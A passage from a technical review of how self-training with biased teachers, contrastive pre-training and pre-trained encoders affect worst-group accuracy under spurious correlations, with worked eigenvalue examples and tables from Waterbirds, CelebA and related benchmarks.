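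The main qualitative prediction after the correction is still that the simplest student's advantage shrinks as the gap between η_U and η_L widens, because the squared gap determines how much of the teacher's error the student inherits. But the threshold of 12.5(p_T − 1) is not good evidence that a real student would fall below its teacher. The paper also derives the difference in error between the majority and minority groups from the original formula, so that result needs the same correction.

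### Experiments with frozen encoders

Liu and colleagues also tested the prediction on image classification, using five pre-trained encoders: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. They tested all ten possible pairs, with the less accurate model as teacher and the more accurate one as student. They froze the encoders and trained only the classification heads.

Besides Waterbirds, the paper uses three datasets. In BFFHQ, the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and gender is the spurious attribute. BG-COCO, which the researchers created, places cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine object classes, with backgrounds that either match the class or are random. It has no clearly defined worst group, so the paper reports only average accuracy for it.

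The researchers measured the student's gain, which is its test accuracy minus its teacher's. They held the labelled data and the size of the pool fixed while varying the pool's minority share, so a change in the gain reflects a change in the student. The table shows how many pairs moved in the predicted direction on the worst group. The balanced teacher learned from equal numbers of majority and minority examples, and the biased teacher learned from the dataset's original mix.

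| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: gain rose with a larger minority share in the pool | Biased teacher: gain fell with a larger minority share in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the corresponding counts for average accuracy were 7 and 9 of 10.

The worst-group curves, averaged over the pairs, slope upwards for balanced teachers and downwards for biased ones. The vertical axis extends down to about −10 points for balanced teachers and −5 for biased ones, so the average student apparently did worse than its teacher in some of the least favourable mixes. But when a biased teacher labelled a pool with the original mix, the average gain was positive on all four datasets.

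The result for balanced teachers is less surprising. Balanced training does not reward a teacher for relying on the background, but if 95% of the pool it labels consists of typical scenes, the background will still predict most of its pseudo-labels. The student can then learn the same shortcut as a model trained with ERM on the original dataset. Adding minority examples to the pool weakens the correlation between background and pseudo-label.

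With a biased teacher, adding minority examples also adds wrong labels. Suppose the teacher is right on 95% of majority examples and 60% of minority ones. Then 6.75% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in a pool with a 5% minority share, compared with 22.5% in a balanced pool, where most of the wrong labels match the background. A student whose encoder already represents birds well may learn more from the mostly correct majority labels than from the balanced pool. This would explain the falling gains, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

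The prediction matched 29 of 30 worst-group comparisons for balanced teachers and 22 of 30 for biased ones, so the evidence is stronger for balanced teachers. The comparisons are not independent, because the ten pairs share five encoders. The test sets are also small. BFFHQ has 198 test images per group, so an accuracy of 80% on one group has a standard deviation of almost three percentage points from chance alone.

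The gain also reflects two changes, because the student has new training data and a better encoder than its teacher. A positive gain therefore does not show that pseudo-labels would improve a model that kept the same encoder, or that the student does better than it would if trained on the original labelled data. The slopes are more informative than the size of the gains because each pair keeps the same two encoders as the pool changes.

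### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

To improve the student when the two shares differ widely, Liu and colleagues add a second stage of training that needs no group labels:

1. Train the student on the whole pseudo-labelled pool.
2. Keep the fraction of the pool on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on these examples, using the teacher's labels and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

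The loss is generalised cross-entropy. If the student gives the pseudo-label probability p, the loss is:

(1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. For larger q, the loss's gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy, so examples have less influence when the student assigns their pseudo-labels a low probability. With q = 0.7, a pseudo-label with a probability of 1% has 4% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, while one with a probability of 90% has 93%.

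The next table gives the average relative improvement in worst-group accuracy over a student trained once. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, skewed pool | Biased teacher, balanced pool | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10.1% | 32.2% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 11.8% | 3.7% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons across the four datasets. The three exceptions all involved the MAE encoder, a biased teacher and a balanced pool.

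When the teacher was biased and the pool was balanced, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct pseudo-labels. Selecting them undid much of the pool's balancing. Confidence filtering also reduces the minority's share in ordinary self-training, but here the filtering helped because it removed many of the teacher's mistakes along with the minority examples. In this setting, training on the whole pool instead of the selected subset lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.7 to 8.6 points, while replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1.5 to 2.4 points.

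The method's tuning gave it an advantage. Liu and colleagues tried up to 14 combinations of q and the fraction kept, and where they needed validation images, they took them from the group-balanced test split. A practitioner without group labels would not have such a set. On Waterbirds, however, Liu and colleagues also tuned a competing method, the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues proposed for weak-to-strong training, and the retrained student's relative worst-group improvement was 3 to 4 percentage points larger.

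Other researchers have tried to decide which teachers or labels to trust when the distribution changes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak models while it trains the student. It outperformed alternatives by over 30% on out-of-distribution tasks, but that figure measures overall performance rather than worst-group accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the teacher's hidden representations to estimate whether each weak label is reliable. To help a minority group, this estimate would have to detect the teacher's confident mistakes.

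### Fixed labels and repeated relabelling

In a balanced pool, bird and background are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues proved that self-training on such data can remove a spurious feature, but Liu and colleagues found that balancing the pool usually reduced the gain from a biased teacher. The results probably differ because of what happens to the pseudo-labels after the first training step.

In a photograph of a waterbird, the bird's core features might add 3 to a classifier's score while the land background subtracts 3.5. The total is −0.5, so the classifier labels it a landbird. Other waterbirds have less misleading backgrounds and get the right label, and training on them reduces the weight on the background. Once that weight has fallen by 20%, the background subtracts only 2.8 and the total is +0.2. If the classifier now relabels the photograph, the label changes to waterbird, and training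 on it also reduces the background weight. If the original label is fixed, training on the photograph keeps pushing the student to use the background.

Fixed labels and repeated relabelling can therefore have the same effect until the model has changed enough to label some examples differently. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, occasional relabelling was enough.

Noisy Student is between these two cases, because it relabels the pool only between rounds.

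| | Liu and colleagues | Noisy Student | Chen and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the labels change | Never | Between rounds, with about three rounds in all | Before every step |
| True labels in the student's training | None | Yes, in every round | None after the initial classifier |
| What lets the student depart from its teacher | Different pre-trained features | Noise, and sometimes a larger network | Updated pseudo-labels |

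Noisy Student's first round therefore has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' setting. Later rounds can correct the teacher's mistakes on the minority group, but only if the first student is better than its teacher on that group. The true labels and the noise may help the first student improve on its teacher, but neither guarantees it.

Frequent relabelling is not enough either. Tent effectively relabels every batch, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set, where bird and background are uncorrelated. A biased teacher may also be initially too inaccurate to meet the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem.

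The two studies also made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared a classifier before and after self-training, whereas Liu and colleagues compared students trained on different pools. A student trained on a balanced pool can outperform its biased teacher even if it would have gained more from a skewed pool. A direct test would keep the encoder and starting classifier the same, vary the pool's minority share and the number of relabellings, and measure accuracy on each group.

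## How contrastive pre-training decides which features are easy to use

Liu and colleagues trained their student models on frozen features, which limited the errors the students could copy from a teacher. Contrastive pre-training produces such features from unlabelled images, before anyone has specified a task. The encoder learns whatever two altered copies of an image still have in common, which in many photographs is the background more often than the object.

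### Positive pairs and the contrastive loss

SimCLR, which *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced, makes two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch. It crops each copy at random, resizes it, distorts its colours and blurs it. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images are negatives. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small additional network maps the features to a vector z. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is:

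−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and the sum covers every other view in the batch. The loss is the cross-entropy for identifying which of those views came from the same image as the given view. It falls when views of the same image have similar vectors and views of different images, called negatives, have different ones. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar negatives count.

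The formula contains no information about birds, so the model can match two crops of a duck photograph using only the grey lake they share, unless the batch contains many similar lakes.

Three other common methods also start from two views of each image. They differ from SimCLR mainly in how they avoid the trivial solution of giving every image the same features.

| Method | What it does with the two views | How it avoids identical features for all images |
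|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Makes their vectors similar | Pushes views of different images apart |
| SwAV | Assigns each view to clusters and predicts one view's assignment from the other view's features | Spreads each batch evenly over the clusters |
| SimSiam | Predicts one view's features from the other's, using a small predictor network | Treats the target features as fixed, so no gradient flows through them |
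| Barlow Twins | Makes each feature agree across the two views | Makes different features uncorrelated with one another |

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) introduced SwAV. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) explains that spreading images evenly over the clusters prevents SwAV from assigning them all to one cluster. Only SimCLR fits the usual definition of contrastive learning, because the other three methods do not directly push pairs of different images apart. Many papers still apply the term, or theory about contrastive losses, to the others. All four depend on the augmentations, because these determine what the two views of an image share.

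### The augmentation graph

HaoChen and colleagues (2021) found a way to calculate which features contrastive pre-training produces. In their augmentation graph, each possible view is a node, and the weight of the edge between two views is the probability that they form a positive pair. A tight crop of reeds could come from a photograph of a duck or of a sparrow, so this crop helps connect the two photographs.

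Their calculation uses a variant called the spectral contrastive loss:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x′))²]

Here f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are a positive pair, and x′ is an unrelated view. The first term rewards similar features for partners, and the second penalises large inner products between unrelated views. The features that minimise this loss are the leading eigenvectors of the graph, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the nodes that keeps its shape when each node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the pattern shrinks. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this loss and InfoNCE, the general form of SimCLR's loss, have the same population minimum except for a change in how they measure similarity, so the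 calculation is relevant to SimCLR too.

Suppose there are four equally large groups: waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land. For simplicity, let each group be a single node. Given one view, the other view of the same photograph looks like:

| Group | Probability |
|---|---|
| The same bird on the same background | 0.70 |
| The other bird on the same background | 0.20 |
| The same bird on the other background | 0.07 |
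| The other bird on the other background | 0.03 |

These numbers are invented. The second is larger than the third because a random crop can easily cut out a beak or a foot but rarely cuts out the whole background.

The background pattern assigns +1 to water and −1 to land. For a view on water, the weighted average over its neighbours is 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.80, so this pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.80. The class pattern assigns +1 to waterbirds and −1 to landbirds, and its eigenvalue is 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.54. The background eigenvalue is larger because the two views share a background 90% of the time but a class only 77% of the time. The other two patterns are a constant one, with an eigenvalue of 1, and one that separates typical scenes from atypical ones (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), with an eigenvalue of 0.46.

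An encoder with three outputs keeps the constant pattern, the background and the class. The background feature is ±0.89 (the square root of 0.80) and the class feature is ±0.73. An encoder with two outputs drops the class, so no probe can separate the birds. Real encoders have hundreds of outputs, but they could still drop the class because real photographs also differ in hundreds of ways.

The background got the larger eigenvalue even though the groups were equal in size. The gap between the two eigenvalues is 2 × (0.20 − 0.07) = 0.26, so which one is larger depends only on whether augmentation more often changes the class alone or the background alone.

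### The labelled images still matter

Hamidieh and colleagues made the same kind of calculation. They call the link between different classes on the same background spurious connectivity, and the link between different backgrounds within a class invariant connectivity. However, they swap the symbols for the two between the definition and the equation, which reverses their comparison of the two features. They conclude that a max-margin probe, the linear classifier with the widest gap between the classes, will separate images by background. In the example above, whether it does depends on which images have labels.

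| Labelled images | What the max-margin probe uses | Accuracy on the remaining groups |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | Class feature only | No groups remain, and all four are correct |
| Both birds, on water only | Class feature only | 100% on land |
| Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land | Both features, with more weight on the background | 0% on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water |

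In the last case, the probe's weights are proportional to 0.89 for the background and 0.73 for the class. A waterbird on land has a background feature of −0.89 and a class feature of +0.73, so its score is −0.80 + 0.54 = −0.26 and the probe labels it a landbird. If augmentation changed the background alone with probability 0.20 and the class alone with probability 0.07, the score would be +0.26 and the probe would classify both minority groups correctly, without training on any labelled examples from either.

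Real training sets usually contain some exceptions. If 95% of the labelled birds are on their typical background, a least-squares probe can still find the class feature. But a penalty on large weights favours the background feature, which has larger values and so needs a smaller weight. In this example, the probe misclassifies both minority groups once the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.46. If the two probabilities are exchanged, no penalty makes the probe misclassify both groups.

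In a probe trained on equally sized groups, the weak class feature instead lowers accuracy by the same amount in every group, so it lowers average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy. For example, if other variation between photographs adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature, a probe can identify the background 96% of the time and the class 93% of the time.

### The conditions under which pre-training transfers

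Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, used the same graph to explain why contrastive pre-training often works well under domain shift. In their example, the classes are clocks and butterflies and the domains are sketches and photographs. The encoder pre-trains on both domains, but only the sketches have labels, which corresponds to the second row of the table above. Their theorem has two conditions:

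1. Augmentation is more likely to leave both class and domain unchanged than to change only one of them.
2. It is more likely to change only the class, or only the domain, than to change both.

If these conditions hold, a linear probe trained on the source domain has a target error of at most a constant times 1/n, where n is the number of examples of each class in each domain. With everything else fixed, halving the gap between the probability of the less likely single change and that of the double change makes this bound four times as large.

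The bird example meets both conditions. If we swap 0.07 and 0.03, the second condition fails. The class pattern's eigenvalue falls to 0.46 and the typical-scene pattern's rises to 0.54, so an encoder with three outputs keeps the typical-scene pattern. This pattern separates waterbirds from landbirds perfectly on water, but its sign is reversed on land, so a probe trained on water misclassifies every bird there.

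The theorem does not require domain-invariant features, which many adaptation methods try to learn. On DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other images, classifiers using SwAV's features could distinguish two domains with an error of about 8%, and two classes about as well. But the directions that encoded class and domain were almost at right angles, so a classifier could use one without the other.

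The next table compares SwAV (SimCLR in the last row) with ERM and with the better of two adaptation methods: SENTRY, which uses self-training, and DANN, which trains features so that the domain is hard to predict from them. Each baseline result is the better of those with standard and strong augmentation. All figures are average accuracies on the target data.

| Benchmark | ERM | Better adaptation method | Contrastive pre-training |
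|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean of 12 domain pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

Contrastive pre-training beat ERM by 7 to 18 points and roughly matched or exceeded the adaptation methods. In the last row, an earlier method called Dirt-T reached 75.3%.

Shen and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing images that connect the domains. They trained a classifier to tell the domains of Living-17 apart and pre-trained SwAV only on the images it classified with the most confidence. Target accuracy was always lower than with random subsets of the same size, and across their experiments, selecting images this way lowered it by 4 to 16%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the connections directly.

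### Measured connectivity on spurious-correlation datasets

Both teams estimated connectivity by training a classifier to tell two groups apart and measuring its error on augmented images. The error is high if augmentation often makes the groups look alike. In the table, "setting" means the domain for the first two datasets and the spurious attribute for the other four. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

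| Dataset | Groups differ only in class | Groups differ only in setting | Groups differ in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 21.4% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet | 32.9% | 27.4% | 25.1% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

On the four spurious-correlation datasets, spurious connectivity (first column) is higher than invariant connectivity (second column), as in the worked example. But all six datasets also satisfy Shen and colleagues' second condition, because each single change is more common than the double change. The two papers' theories are therefore compatible. The same encoder can transfer well from labels in one domain and still lead to errors on minority groups when class and background are correlated in the labelled data.

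The measurements are only a rough guide to what augmentation does. Hamidieh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to features from CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, so a high error may mean that CLIP's features separate two kinds of bird poorly even without augmentation. The choice of classifier can also change which error is larger. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet instead of training classifiers from scratch, the error for groups differing only in class fell to 1.4%, below the 4.6% for groups differing only in domain.

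The ratio of spurious to invariant connectivity also doesn't predict which datasets are hardest. It is 3.8 for the coloured digits, 2.8 for CelebA, 2.3 for Waterbirds and 1.2 for MetaShift. The theory predicts lower worst-group accuracy where the ratio is higher, but SimSiam's accuracy falls in the same order as the ratio, from 80.7% on the digits to 42.3% on MetaShift. This comparison doesn't support the theory, but it can't refute it either, because it covers only four datasets and they differ greatly in difficulty.

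### SimSiam, resampling and LateTVG

Hamidieh and colleagues ran their SimSiam test, with its balanced linear probe, on four datasets besides Waterbirds. They also resampled the pre-training images in three ways: matching the mix of groups in the validation data, shrinking all groups to the size of the smallest ("downsampled"), or repeating minority images until all groups were the same size ("upsampled"). In Spurious CIFAR-10, each image has added lines whose colour correlates with the class. All figures outside the first column are worst-group accuracies.

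| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Validation mix | Downsampled | Upsampled | LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Coloured digits | 82.1% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 55.8% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.1% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 24.1% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

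Resampling had no consistent effect. Upsampling helped by 4 points on CelebA and hurt by 19 on Spurious CIFAR-10, where the original encoder's results also varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of almost 9 points). The worked example suggests that equal groups are not enough partly because resampling doesn't change what a crop removes from a photograph. Downsampling also discards data, and upsampling repeats the same few minority images.

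SimSiam's features provide more direct evidence that pre-training favoured the background on Waterbirds. When Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the connectivity test on them, classifiers confused the two kinds of bird on the same background 44.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers confused the two backgrounds behind the same kind of bird only 9.4% of the time. The features therefore contained a lot of easily readable information about the background and very little about the bird.

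Hamidieh and colleagues propose a remedy called LateTVG, which changes the features instead of the images. During pre-training, one view of an image passes through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in its last layers set to zero. Training makes the two outputs agree. They reason that the last layers store easily learned features, so disturbing those layers should force the encoder to learn harder ones. The method needs no class or group labels during pre-training, but choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

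The table gives LateTVG's mean over the five best pruning settings. The paper's main results use only the best setting and are higher, at 79.6% for MetaShift and 56.3% for Waterbirds. But these exceed the average accuracies listed for the same datasets, 70.1% and 54.8%, and a single model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average accuracy. The five-setting means also favour the method somewhat, because they omit its worse settings. The 18-point gain on MetaShift is probably real, but the gain on Waterbirds is under 4 points, and the probe there still does little better than guessing. On the coloured digits, LateTVG was 3.5 points worse than ordinary SimSiam.

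A test on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, is also inconclusive. SimSiam's features gave 79.5% accuracy on the original photographs and 61.6% with the object greyed out, so the surroundings alone were often enough to identify the class. LateTVG's heaviest pruning lowered both accuracies by 11 points. Lighter pruning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the original photographs and by 2 to 6 points on three versions without the object, which is better evidence of reduced reliance on the surroundings.

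All the encoders started from random weights, and the datasets are small for self-supervised pre-training. Encoders pre-trained on large public collections do much better with the same kind of probe. But small datasets are not the whole explanation, because the same architecture trained with labels reached 83.5% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, it reached only 41.1%, below SimSiam.

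Pre-training also left out SimSiam's usual colour distortion. Colour is the spurious feature in the coloured digits, so this removed the augmentation most likely to help there. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the probe. On CelebA, penalising the probe's weights raised it from 66.1% to 77.5% with the same encoder.

### How easy features suppress others

The eigenvalue calculation assumes that training finds the best possible features. In practice, an encoder may stop learning once a few easy features are enough to match the views, a problem called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this by placing two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept one digit at 20 pixels wide, enlarged the other from 20 to 80, and measured how well a linear probe could read a 20-pixel digit.

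| Encoder | Other digit 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, the encoder lost almost all information about the small digit, while its accuracy on the large one stayed near 99%. The encoder trained with labels lost no information. If the task were to read the small digit, the large digit would serve as the background.

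In another experiment, the researchers gave each image extra channels containing a random number, which augmentation left unchanged, so both views shared it. A few bits of this number were enough to ruin the features learned from the picture. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 values, about as many as there are images in a large batch, so the encoder can match most views using the number alone. Larger batches are not a practical remedy, because each additional bit roughly doubles the batch size needed. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, suffered much less. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also showed suppression in preliminary tests.

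Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that reaching the lowest possible contrastive loss does not guarantee that an encoder learns a given feature. If each feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere and there are unlimited negatives, an encoder that ignores the feature can reach that loss, and so can one that separates all the feature's values. They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse, so the encoder with the lowest loss could be the wrong choice for a task that depends on shape.

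The temperature, τ, changes which features the encoder learns. The influence of a negative on training is proportional to exp(similarity/τ), so a negative with similarity 0.8 has about three times the influence of one with similarity 0.2 at τ = 0.5, and more than 160,000 times at τ = 0.05. If the encoder already recognises colour, the most similar negatives are images of the same colour, and it has to use shape or texture to tell them apart. Robinson and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved how well the encoder represented shape and texture, but at the expense of colour. Their alternative, implicit feature modification, makes the matching task harder by subtracting a small constant from the similarity of each positive pair and adding a small constant to the similarity of each negative pair. Training on this loss together with the ordinary one improved the representation of all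 three features. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as suppressed if no linear function of the encoder's output reproduces it exactly. A feature can therefore count as suppressed even if the output contains all the information about it, as long as a linear probe cannot recover it exactly. The paper's loss rewards variation between images relative to variation between views of the same image. The paper reports better results than self-supervised baselines, including in diagnosing a rare leukaemia, but the held-out group for that task had only 24 patients.

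### Pairs that break the correlation

If the choice of pairs determines the features, then using positive pairs with different backgrounds, or negative pairs with the same background, should make the class easier to predict from the features. In the four-group example, using positive pairs with different backgrounds raises the probability that only the background changes within a pair, which raises the eigenvalue of the class pattern.

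*Correct-N-Contrast* selects such pairs using class labels. Zhang and colleagues first train an ordinary ERM model, whose predictions tend to follow the spurious feature. Their positives are images of the same class with different ERM predictions, and their negatives are images of different classes with the same prediction. They also proved why similar features for two groups of one class can help:

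worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × C × d + sampling error

All terms refer to one class. B limits the size of the final layer's weights, C limits how steeply the loss changes, and d is the largest average distance between the features of two groups in the class. A small d is not enough without a low average loss, because an encoder that gives every image the same features has d = 0 but is useless. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the next-best method without group labels in training.

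Selecting the pairs is harder without class labels. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a second model to estimate hidden properties such as background or style, then fill each batch with images whose estimates match, so that the background no longer distinguishes one image from another. This raised SimCLR's average accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 70.2% to 73.3%. They prove that the method gives the best worst-case performance over a set of distributions if the class-like information and the spurious information can both be recovered from each view. They do not prove that the second model's estimates correspond to the spurious feature. If the estimates captured the bird instead, the same procedure would make the bird less useful and the background more useful.

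*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generates versions of each Waterbirds photograph with random backgrounds, pre-trains an encoder to give these versions similar features, and then trains the classifier with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with the pre-training stage and 89.6% when group DRO trained directly on the generated images. This suggests that pairing the images during pre-training added about three points beyond any benefit from the images alone. But the worst group has at most a few thousand test images and possibly only 642, in which case each score would have a standard deviation of about a point. The full method is also only about a point above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with group DRO and no generated images.

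## What pre-trained encoders fix and what they leave

Hamidieh and colleagues trained their encoders from random weights on small datasets. In practice, people usually start with an encoder pre-trained on millions or billions of images, then adapt it to their labels by fine-tuning the whole network or fitting a linear probe. Such an encoder often performs better on kinds of input that the labelled data lacks, and it often represents the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use. But if a spurious feature predicts the label in the labelled data, the adapted classifier can still rely on it.

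### New inputs and biased labels

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separately examines two reasons a classifier can fail on new data. The first is poor extrapolation, where the target data contains something new, such as night photographs when all the labelled ones show daylight. The second is bias, where every kind of input appears among the labelled examples, but a spurious feature predicts the label there and not in the target data. The paper's rule of thumb is that pre-training helps with poor extrapolation but not with bias. Waterbirds on land are a case of bias, because the training set contains 56 of them.

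The theoretical argument uses logistic regression. Each input x has a label y of +1 or −1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights w to minimise:

Σ log(1 + exp(−y × w·x))

Suppose all the labelled inputs lie in a subspace W, so that some directions of variation are missing from the data. Starting from weights w₀, training ends at:

w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

The first term, w*, lies in W and depends only on the labelled data. The gradient is a weighted sum of the labelled inputs, so each step lies in W and leaves the part of w₀ perpendicular to W unchanged. Within W the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. Pre-training only changes w₀ in this model, so it can affect predictions only for inputs with a component perpendicular to W.

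Suppose a bird classifier has one weight each for the bird, the background and darkness, and the darkness feature is zero in every labelled photograph. Training on those photographs never changes the darkness weight. If that weight starts at a large random value, it will push every night photograph towards the same class, whereas pre-training might have set it near zero. The bird and background weights end at the same values either way, so pre-training doesn't change how much the classifier relies on the background.

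The argument leaves out that pre-training also supplies the features in a deep network, and better features can change what the classifier learns from the same labels. The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if the model can fit every labelled example, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds, because larger weights then always lower the loss.

### Testing the two failures separately

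Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four distribution shifts from ImageNet and measured effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what source accuracy predicts. They used models trained from scratch as the baseline.

| Shift | Labelled data | Target data | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated tint | Half the images have a tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | All images have a random tint | Close to zero |
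| Class frequencies | Half the classes are rare | The other half are rare | Close to zero |
| New tint | No added tint | All images have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright images | Upside-down images | Substantial |

The two tint shifts are the most informative pair because their target images are tinted in the same way and only the labelled data differs. Pre-training helped when the tints were new, but not when the model had learned from the labelled data to use them.

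The pre-trained encoders in this experiment were CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and AugReg, which was trained on images with class labels. Neither is purely self-supervised. The theorem holds for any starting weights, so we expect self-supervised encoders to behave similarly, but the experiment didn't include any.

The pattern was similar for natural images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from each of three shifted test sets, then used it to separate images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not. On sketches and artistic renditions, 55 pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that could not pass, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But only 162 of the sketches could pass, so chance could move a model's accuracy on them by about four points. On ImageNetV2, which closely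 resembles ImageNet, no pre-trained model gained more than 1.8 points, even though the largest was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues, who pre-trained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The network became highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

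### Where the rule of thumb is weakest

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the labelled images the tint of their class, instead of 50%, the pre-trained models did show some effective robustness. They argue that randomly tinted images were now so rare that they were almost new, and that pre-trained models generalise better from a few such examples. They cite a similar finding for language models. This exception matters for minority groups, which often make up much less than 10% of the data.

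It may partly explain why Waterbirds and CelebA gave such different results in a larger comparison. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained 78 networks on each dataset with ERM, using many architectures and kinds of pre-training. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy was 51%, although average accuracy reached 96.2%. On Waterbirds, many networks scored about 20% on the worst group, but a large convolutional network pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images scored 88.9%.

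Another reason is that the full ImageNet collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so pre-training had already taught the network to recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues froze a similar network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer on balanced data, and got a worst-group accuracy of 94%. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds first raised this to only 94.3%. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of whether a method learns good features, especially with large-scale pre-training. A high score may show only that the encoder was pre-trained on similar birds.

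Even when effective robustness is zero, pre-training that raises ordinary accuracy may raise worst-group accuracy too, just as the two rise together in models trained from scratch.

### Encoders compared by worst-group accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared encoders on Waterbirds and CheXpert. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays where the task is to detect any abnormality, and its groups combine the label with one of six patient attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) and after then retraining the last layer on data with groups of equal size. DINO is a self-supervised method in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. ViT-B is a mid-sized vision transformer.

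| Network | Pre-training | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, retrained | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 1.2 million | 76.5% | 90.2% | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 1.2 million | 72.9% | 89.1% | 43.0% | 72.8% |
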